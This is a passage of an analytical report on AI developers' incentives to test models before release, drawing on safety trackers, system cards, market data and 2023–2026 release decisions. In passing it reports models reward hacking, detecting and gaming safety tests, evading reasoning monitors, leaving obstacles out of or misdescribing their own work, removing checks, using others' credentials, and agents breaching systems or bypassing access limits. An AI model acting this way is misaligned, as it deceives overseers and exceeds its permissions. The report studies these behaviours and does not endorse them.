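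The bad systems were also easy to recognise, since they were wrong 85% of the time and participants saw each error at once. Serious misbehaviour is much rarer. If one model misbehaves once in every 10,000 answers and a rival's model twice, a buyer would have to check about 235,000 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards.

Participants had a harder task than real buyers in one respect, because the systems changed every round and participants could learn only about the market as a whole. A company may send the same model thousands of requests, but as with Tsoy's travel agencies, repeated use mainly helps buyers detect frequent errors.

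### What a buyer can look up

The most detailed source is usually the developer's own system card. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes at length from OpenAI's card for the two models. The card reports that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Few customers could have discovered either fact themselves. But the card compares these models with an earlier OpenAI model, so it doesn't help much in choosing between OpenAI and a rival.

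Outside testers can run the same test on every developer's models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

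Another benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which did best, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it rates.

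These gaps are strong evidence against the simplest form of the assumption, that buyers can tell nothing about alignment. A buyer who reads the tracker can rule out some models without knowing how long any developer spent testing, but choosing among the leaders is harder. Another outside tester, peralice (2026), found in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time on an unfinished benchmark and Fable 5.2 about 10% of the time, whereas the two models were level on Gray Swan's scenarios. Both results may be correct for the tasks tested, but a buyer has no obvious way to know which tasks resemble its own.

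#### Grades for companies

Other ratings cover companies instead of models. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The overall grades use the American scale, in which an A is worth 4.0. The risk assessment grade covers testing for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside testers, so it is the most relevant to the choice between a thorough and a quick release.

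| Company | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F |

The index separates the three leaders from the rest but gives all three the same grade for risk assessment, so a customer choosing among them would learn little about which had tested most thoroughly. The index also uses evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before the release of several current models.

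The overall score covers matters as different as military contracts, whistleblower protection and positions on regulation, and each expert decides how much weight to give them. Reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause development, which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents as a sign that the voluntary safety system is eroding. Such criticism is useful to know about a company, but it doesn't measure the company's product. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) likewise warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. The institute also campaigns, and it organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

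*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures how much companies disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. New indicators may explain part of the fall in the average, since the 2025 edition was the first to change the original list. A high score doesn't mean a model is safe, because a company can disclose a lot about a badly aligned model.

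Buyers may soon have better reports from outside evaluators. In November, OpenAI engaged four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings.

### Whether business buyers ask for safety

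Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclose considerably more than other developers, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The gap is widest for information about how they build their models, where the four business sellers score around five times as high on average as the other nine. This fits Tsoy's argument that business customers reward safety that the public cannot see.

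This is weak support, though, because four companies are a small group and they may disclose more for other reasons, such as having fewer valuable secrets to protect. Details of how a company built its model also don't show that the finished model behaves well. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. If customers strongly rewarded disclosure, companies would probably respond more uniformly.

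Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told reporters that firms hosting an open model themselves want to know that it has reasonable alignment built in. His company stands to gain from that demand, but the claim is plausible because a firm that runs its own copy of a model cannot rely on the developer's filters. Kolter hopes the tracker will start a race to the top.

A survey that asked business buyers to rank safety against price and capability would indicate how many customers might move to a safer supplier (d in the two-developer model), but not how often they could recognise one (r). A buyer who sincerely ranks safety first may still choose the more capable model, because the buyer can see a difference in capability but not in safety.

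### When the developer does not know either

Disclosure or an audit can reveal that a developer skipped a test or that its model failed one. But disclosure can't help when a developer has finished every test and still doesn't know how its model will behave after release, because the developer then knows no more than its customers do.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

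*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Neo Research, the laboratory behind the finding, identified Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that can tell when they are being tested, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats such awareness as a limit on the company's own fixed tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) explains that stronger models notice when software tools give inconsistent replies or obstacles look planted, so newer models may recognize a test that older ones did not.

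#### Tests can err in either direction

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and peralice's experiment found this in Claude Fable 5.2. In a task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

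Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite. The two OpenAI researchers compared models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records of real programming work. According to Infobae, all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

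How a model interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised the test. Models that correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that identified it as resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they treated the warning as an attack. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The tests matched real cases only approximately, and the sample was only six models.

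The evidence suggests that a test score can be too high for one model and too low for another, so buyers can't simply discount every score, and a ranking may put models in the wrong order even when every tester is honest. Mowshowitz also argues that steady scores from increasingly capable models should worry people, since he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow.

### How the two kinds of ignorance change the incentive to test

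The worked example assumed that a thorough evaluation cuts the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 2%. If tests miss more problems, the chance stays closer to 10%. The table shows how the payoffs then change if everything else about the two developers stays the same. In the last column, buyers always know which developer was thorough and reward it in proportion to the failures it prevents, starting from the 30% of the market assumed earlier.

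| Chance of failure after thorough testing | Gain to each if both test | Gain from haste if testing is hidden | Gain from haste if testing is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 15 | −15 |
| 6% | 4 | 17 | 2 |
| 8% | 0 | 18 | 10.5 |
| 9% | −2 | 18.5 | 14.8 |

The first row is the original example, in which rushing is unprofitable if buyers can see who tested thoroughly. In the second row, tests catch only 40% of failures, so well-informed buyers have less reason to reward testing. Each developer still gains 2 by rushing, although both would be better off if both tested, so the prisoner's dilemma remains even when buyers can see who tested thoroughly.

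If tests catch fewer than a fifth of failures, the developers are in a deadlock. In the last row, the tests are still worth their cost to society if a failure does more than 400 in total damage, twice what the failure costs the two developers. But a critic could fairly question whether testing was the right precaution to require.

Buyers may also misjudge how much tests reveal. If they think an evaluation catches most failures when it catches few, they will reward a developer for tests that hardly make the model safer. A developer could then attract buyers by running many familiar tests, even if searching for unfamiliar problems would prevent more harm.

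Current tests do catch some misbehaviour. OpenAI also uses AI agents with large amounts of computing power to look for it. Infobae reports that the search found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that stood in their way and fabricated records without telling the user. In the work on Fable 5.2, peralice first thought the automated graders had wrongly flagged the model for cheating, but closer inspection showed that it had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. A developer in a hurry could easily have missed this.

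Time spent investigating a model can still prevent failures, but another week of the same fixed tests may prevent very few. Real use provides a different kind of evidence. Hsu and Arnesen found that models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. A developer can collect evidence from real use only by letting its own staff or a limited group of customers use the model.

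This strengthens the case for limited release. Suppose laboratory tests alone leave a 6% chance of failure, while watching a small group of users for the same period leaves 4%. The developer would get a safer model and keep more of its lead. It could justify releasing to everyone at once in the same way, since more users generate more evidence, but that would expose all of them to any failure it had not yet found. Even a limited release exposes some people, and a model that can attack outside systems may do its damage before the developer learns anything from watching it.

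## Market data on the advantage of releasing first

If buyers cannot tell which developer tested thoroughly, the temptation to rush a release depends on how many customers an early release wins and how long they stay. In the two-developer model this was the share f, and the 15% in the example was invented. Market data are only indirect evidence of the real figure, because most of them concern companies that were months ahead with a new kind of product. A developer deciding whether to finish its tests is usually choosing whether to release a few weeks earlier or later, and its product is a better version of something its rivals also sell.

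### Consumers have largely stayed with ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several months before Google and Anthropic offered the public comparable chatbots. By August 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. In May 2025, Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had only 2% of ChatGPT's consumer traffic, according to data from the web analytics firm Similarweb cited in Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*. Claude was already selling well to businesses by then.

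Google has done much better as a late entrant. Its Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026. A monthly count includes people who open an app only occasionally, so ChatGPT probably still has more regular users. Google could put Gemini into Search, Android and Chrome, which Anthropic could not do with Claude. A company that already reaches most consumers can apparently make up for a late start.

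ChatGPT is the clearest case of a lasting first-mover advantage in AI, but it is weak evidence that releasing a few weeks earlier matters now. Someone who has used ChatGPT for three years is unlikely to leave because its next version arrives six weeks after a rival's. The habit that preserves OpenAI's lead should also protect it during a delay, and it limits what a challenger can gain by hurrying. Consumer habit therefore gives companies much more reason to race to launch a new kind of product than to rush each update.

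### Business customers are attached but have few long contracts

Anthropic's growth is the best evidence that a company can start late and still win business customers. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. But the market was growing so fast that Anthropic may have won mostly new spending and taken little from OpenAI.

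Anthropic published far more detail on 26 October, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering. Models released between April and September brought in over 80% of its revenue from July to September, according to a sentence from the filing quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic also says that each new version of Claude has increased sales.

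The 80% mainly measures how quickly customers upgrade, so it is weaker evidence for releasing early than it seems. Customers can move from an old version of Claude to a new one with little effort, and many would have kept paying for the old one if the new one had been late. A company that replaced all its models every six months would report close to 100% even if it won no customers from rivals.

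The prospectus also gives a net revenue retention of about 900%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* explains that for every $100 customers spent a year earlier, the same group, including those who left, now spends about $900. In June, the research firm PitchBook (2026) had conservatively estimated 140%. Customers as a group clearly did not abandon Anthropic, but the figure doesn't show how many left. It would be the same if half had left and the rest had spent 18 times as much.

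Many of these customers have no long-term commitment and could cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come, which is less than 11 weeks of sales at its third-quarter rate. Sacra finds that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and shift work between them as new releases change which model is best at a task.

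Technical dependence may be a stronger reason for customers to stay. In a Zapier poll of 500 American executives, cited in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. But the poll asked about a sudden shutdown, and switching is easier for a company that plans the move over several weeks. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud platforms, and on at least one of them, Google's, customers can buy either Claude or its rival Gemini.

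Business customers do not seem to switch models quickly or completely, but they can move part of their work when a better model appears. A company that releases early can win some of that work, then lose it when a rival releases its next model.

### Developers can switch through a common interface

Software developers can switch models most easily. Services such as OpenRouter offer hundreds of models through one interface, so switching may require little more than changing a name in the code. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) of activity on OpenRouter, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenRouter benefits if customers believe they need many models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so both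 have a commercial interest in how readers see this market.

Most users in the study left a model within months, but some early groups stayed longer. About 40% of the people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using it five months later. People who started later left faster. Aubakirova and colleagues think the early users had found the first model able to do a particular job, built their software around it and had little reason to change.

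The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it against others. People who try a model in its first weeks may already be more committed users, and people who join later have newer alternatives to try. The study also tracks models rather than developers, so someone who moved from Claude Sonnet 4 to its successor would count as lost even though Anthropic kept the customer. Loyalty to a developer may therefore be stronger than the 40% suggests.

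Even if the explanation is right, a model gains these loyal users by being the first to solve their problem, not just by being released early. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had no group of early users who stayed. A developer that delays a release by six weeks loses such users only if a rival solves the same problem in that time.

Other OpenRouter data suggest a limited kind of customer loyalty to AI models. In the latest month studied in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), only 35.8% of applications used two or more models, and the typical application sent all its work to one. But these monthly figures don't show whether an application switched models from one month to the next.

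Developers can move work between models quickly. Vercel is another service that gives them a choice of models. Open models, which anyone can download and run, handled 13% of the text there in April 2026 and more than half in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. Developers seem to have moved large amounts of cheap work to open models while continuing to pay Anthropic for the work they valued most.

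Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI released the first version of Codex in April. Sacra describes this as a head start for Anthropic. Code generation was already a key source of Anthropic's revenue in May 2025, but the company was also known for models that excel at programming, Mediafax reported. Claude's quality may explain its success with developers as well as the two-month lead does. Coding tools therefore provide some evidence of developer loyalty, but no clear evidence that releasing first created it.

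### How long a lead lasts

A lead in capability is usually short. Epoch AI, a research institute, counted how often the lead changed hands between 2024 and mid-2026 and found that each lead lasted a median of about seven weeks. A two-week delay would leave most of such a lead intact, but a 12-week delay would outlast it. Individual leads can be shorter or longer than the median, and a new model can take first place by a margin too small for customers to notice.

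Open models take longer to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that they trail closed models by about four months on average, TechCentral.ie reports. A developer that delays a release by 12 weeks therefore gives up roughly 70% of the time in which customers could not get similar performance from an open model. Open models are also cheaper. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

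Anthropic's third-quarter results may show what happens when a company loses the lead. Its revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models being weaker relative to its rivals' models. He says people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Astra can explain only a little of the slowdown, because OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, four weeks before the quarter ended. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, but third-quarter growth would still have been only about 52% without them.

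If Mowshowitz is right, being behind on quality slowed Anthropic's growth but did not reduce its sales. If so, releasing too soon may also be risky, since customers who dislike a model can leave no matter how early it came out.

### Why releases so often fall close together

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, 5 February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* contrasts that launch with Amodei's call to slow the release of new capabilities.

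Some releases would fall close together by chance. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic each released ten models a year on random dates. On average, 1.4 pairs a year, with one release from each company, would fall within two days of each other, and the chance of two or more such pairs would be about 40%. Releases are more frequent across the industry. According to NDTV, ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, and the main American developers launched or updated at least 10 to 12.

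Companies may also choose similar dates without cutting any tests. They may aim for the same conference, or get new chips at about the same time. A company may even hold back a finished model until a rival makes an announcement, in which case the dates are close because it waited. The nineteen days between Astra and Opus 5.5 are too few to develop a new model from scratch, so Anthropic must have done most of the work earlier. It could have shortened the final tests in response to Astra, but we cannot tell from the dates whether it did. Evidence of haste would have to include the planned release date, the planned tests, and what the company changed after learning of its rival's plans.

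### What a delay might cost

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer earns $1.3 billion a week, Anthropic's average in the third quarter of 2026. A new model would raise sales to existing customers by 10% from the day of its release. It would also lead the market until a rival overtook it seven weeks after the planned release date, and the rival's timing would not depend on what the developer did. Each week in the lead, the developer would win new customers worth another 1% of revenue. Once the rival overtook it, some of these customers would stay for the rest of the year and the others would leave at once.

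The table shows the revenue lost in the year after the planned date:

| Share of newly won customers who stay | Two-week delay | Six-week delay | Twelve-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 40% | $0.9 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 90% | $1.5 billion | $4.3 billion | $5.6 billion |

With 40% retention, a six-week delay costs just under 4% of the year's revenue. Another six weeks of delay costs only about $1 billion more, because a developer that is six weeks late has little of its lead left. If the lead lasted 14 weeks instead of seven, a two-week delay would cost only slightly more, at $1.0 billion, but a 12-week delay would cost $5.3 billion instead of $3.6 billion.

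The 10% and the 1% are guesses, and the calculation ignores growth, which would make the losses larger for a company expanding as fast as Anthropic. Lost profit would be smaller than lost revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar in the first half of 2026 after paying for marketing, partners' fees and the computing used to serve customers. At that rate, losing $2.5 billion in revenue would reduce the money left for research and profit by about $1.7 billion.

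A shortage of computing power could further reduce the sales a company loses by delaying a release, because it cannot lose sales it had no capacity to make. Anthropic's prospectus says that demand for its models consistently exceeds the computing power available. However, a new model that needs less computing for each task can relieve the shortage, and delaying its release would also postpone that gain.

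Investors may worry company leaders more than customers do. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure to keep improving their models to justify valuations in the trillions of dollars. According to TechCentral.ie, Anthropic's expected value fell from about $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion as its growth slowed. That drop is about 90 times the largest loss in the table. AI and chip shares were also falling around that time, so slower growth may not explain the whole drop. But a company about to sell shares could have a strong reason to avoid a weak quarter, even if nearly all its customers would have waited.

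### The data that would settle the question

Researchers would need to track what the same customers spend with each developer before and after a release. OpenRouter and Ramp hold such records for part of the market. Delays and interruptions unrelated to a model's quality would provide a fairer test than a simple comparison of early and late releases, because a company may delay a weak model or rush one it expects to do well.

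One such interruption happened in the summer of 2026. Jan Karstens of the software company Avantra told ITPro that Anthropic had to switch off its top models for everyone after receiving an order to block foreign nationals from them. He says teams that had prepared to lose a supplier barely noticed, while the others had to scramble. If spending records showed that most customers who left during the interruption came back once the models returned, developers would have much less reason to fear a few more weeks of testing.

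## The record of release decisions from 2023 to 2026

Market data suggest what a developer might lose by waiting, but they don't show whether any developer has cut its tests to avoid that loss. Companies make these decisions in private, so outsiders rely on company statements, named employees and evaluators, and anonymous sources quoted in the press. Companies have reasons to describe their testing favourably, and an unnamed critic may have seen only part of it. The most reliable cases are those in which a company confirms at least some of its critics' claims.

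### Shorter tests as rivals caught up

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It says it spent six of those months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, with help from more than 50 outside experts. It also asked forecasters how to keep the release from speeding up the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would help, but OpenAI went ahead with the release.

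Even GPT-4's long evaluation had gaps. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, could not fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities, and it did not test the final version. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

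Anthropic also held back a model. In spring 2022 it trained the first version of Claude and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 it said it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime, which left little point in continuing to hold Claude back.

By the spring of 2024, OpenAI had close rivals. That July, the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team, speaking anonymously, said they had felt pressed to rush a new set of tests for GPT-4o so that the company could launch it in May. OpenAI had also invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of its testing team, also unnamed, confirmed that the tests had been squeezed into a single week but said that was enough time to complete them. A spokeswoman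 said that OpenAI had not cut corners but that the launch had been stressful for staff.

The Wall Street Journal later reported, again from unnamed people, that executives had wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, and it came out the day before the conference opened. This is the most direct evidence that a developer hurried its tests because of a particular rival, but it depends on anonymous accounts of what the executives wanted. Jan Leike, who resigned that month as co-leader of an OpenAI safety team, wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, but he was describing the company in general, not the tests of GPT-4o.

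In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. It cited eight people familiar with the testing. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

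Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can finish in a day what once took a team several weeks, but they are not much help in finding an ability that people discover only after experimenting with a model for two months. We would need to know which tests OpenAI had dropped to tell efficiency from haste, and neither the newspaper's sources nor the company gave a list.

METR supported part of the story under its own name. When OpenAI released its o3 model that month, METR wrote that it had tested the model for a relatively short time with only simple tools, and that more effort might well have revealed greater abilities. Axios found that outside testers were still complaining about short access in 2026.

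More time would not have prevented every bad release. Later in April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI explained afterwards that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had gone ahead because the automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. It admitted that this was the wrong decision.

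OpenAI seems to have spent less time testing its models as its lead shrank, from months for GPT-4 to a week for GPT-4o and days for some later models. The model by Armstrong and colleagues would predict this, since it assumes that a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. But three cases from one company are a weak test of that model. OpenAI also began releasing models more often, and a model that differs little from the previous one needs less new testing.

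### Models released before their safety reports

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card (Google's term for a system card) about three weeks later. The company said it had tested the model for safety and that the card was not yet due because the release was experimental, although the public could already use the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the safety commitments that it and other developers had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

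xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card on 20 August, six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly criticised the missing report. Both work for competitors, but OpenAI had recently published no system card at all for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

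A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late or short. A company may finish its tests and publish the results slowly because nobody requires it to hurry. But if a typical lead lasts about seven weeks, as Epoch AI estimated, a report that appears after six weeks is unavailable to buyers for most of the period in which an early release wins customers. The developer can then gain the advantage of going first before anyone can check how carefully it tested.

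### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches certain levels of dangerous ability. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the "Critical" level could open new ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that applies if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of danger.

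To lower its own requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has really done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The company reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous system is available elsewhere.

The clause is a conditional strategy in which a player cooperates as long as the others do. It makes sense in a stag hunt but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

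The clause might also deter rivals, as retaliation does in the repeated game. But its conditions prevent OpenAI from responding quickly, and a rival may have won early customers by the time OpenAI has confirmed the facts. A rival can also cut its tests short without triggering the clause if its model has comparable safeguards on paper.

Critics objected that the clause gives OpenAI an excuse in advance for weakening its standards. The least careful company could also set the standard for everyone. Suppose two developers have safeguards rated 80 out of 100 and a third has safeguards rated 20. If the first two have OpenAI's clause, each may lower its safeguards to just above 20. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company judges for itself whether it has met the condition.

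Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pausing if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic would now delay development only if it considered itself the leader of the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

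Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that promises to act alone no longer made sense when competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment at which people would become alarmed.

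The leadership condition resembles the result by Armstrong and colleagues, in which only a developer with a clear lead can take full precautions without losing the race. If every developer adopts the condition, two that are level would not have to stop, because neither is the leader. Yet the race is most dangerous at that point in Armstrong and colleagues' models. A leader would also have little time to act if its lead lasted only seven weeks.

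These clauses set the minimum a company has promised, and the company can do more. When OpenAI's Astra model approached the Critical level in 2026, OpenAI paused work that did not meet its requirements instead of lowering them.

### Pauses and limited releases in 2026

Anthropic's longest known delay of 2026 began before that summer's security incidents. The company kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public while selected partners used it to repair their software. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model in September.

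OpenAI's restraint began with Astra's ability to hack. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. John Strand, who owns a security company, pointed out that AI companies had warned others about such dangers for more than a year without putting the safeguards in place themselves.

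Altman still wanted to release Astra widely. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) quotes him as saying it was not a good strategy to "keep powerful models to a chosen few". His position conflicted with Anthropic's approach to Mythos, at least as a long-term policy.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider pause. It had stopped training its latest models for two weeks and resumed under tighter controls, and it was holding back the largest training run it had ever planned. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. According to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), a planned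 system for monitoring models' reasoning would alert staff to suspicious behaviour within 30 minutes but need 20% more computing power.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the first pause. The company may have completed much security work in that time, but customers did not have to wait long. A pause in training or internal work also differs from a thorough release in the two-developer model, because it can postpone future models without extending the tests of a finished one.

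Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security, but he implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

OpenAI paused again in late September, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports that this was the second such pause in three months. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that the incidents before it included unauthorised access to government websites and an agent that got around limits on its internet access to reach a public chatbot. Webtekno adds that it was still unclear whether the pause had ended when OpenAI's leaders wrote about it on 30 November.

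On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns among its researchers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Of OpenAI's decisions that autumn, this comes closest to choosing a thorough release over a quick one, because the company had a product ready to launch and held it back after a bad finding. But by December OpenAI had published a system card for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so it did not go without a new flagship for long.

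#### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Amodei announced several decisions in one essay, and some news reports ran them together. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, for example, treats the six weeks as a delay to a release. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* keeps the decisions apart:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. Smaller research projects continued.
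- It postponed the general release of some new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough for them.
- It limited the use of one model inside the company while testing continued.
- It began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

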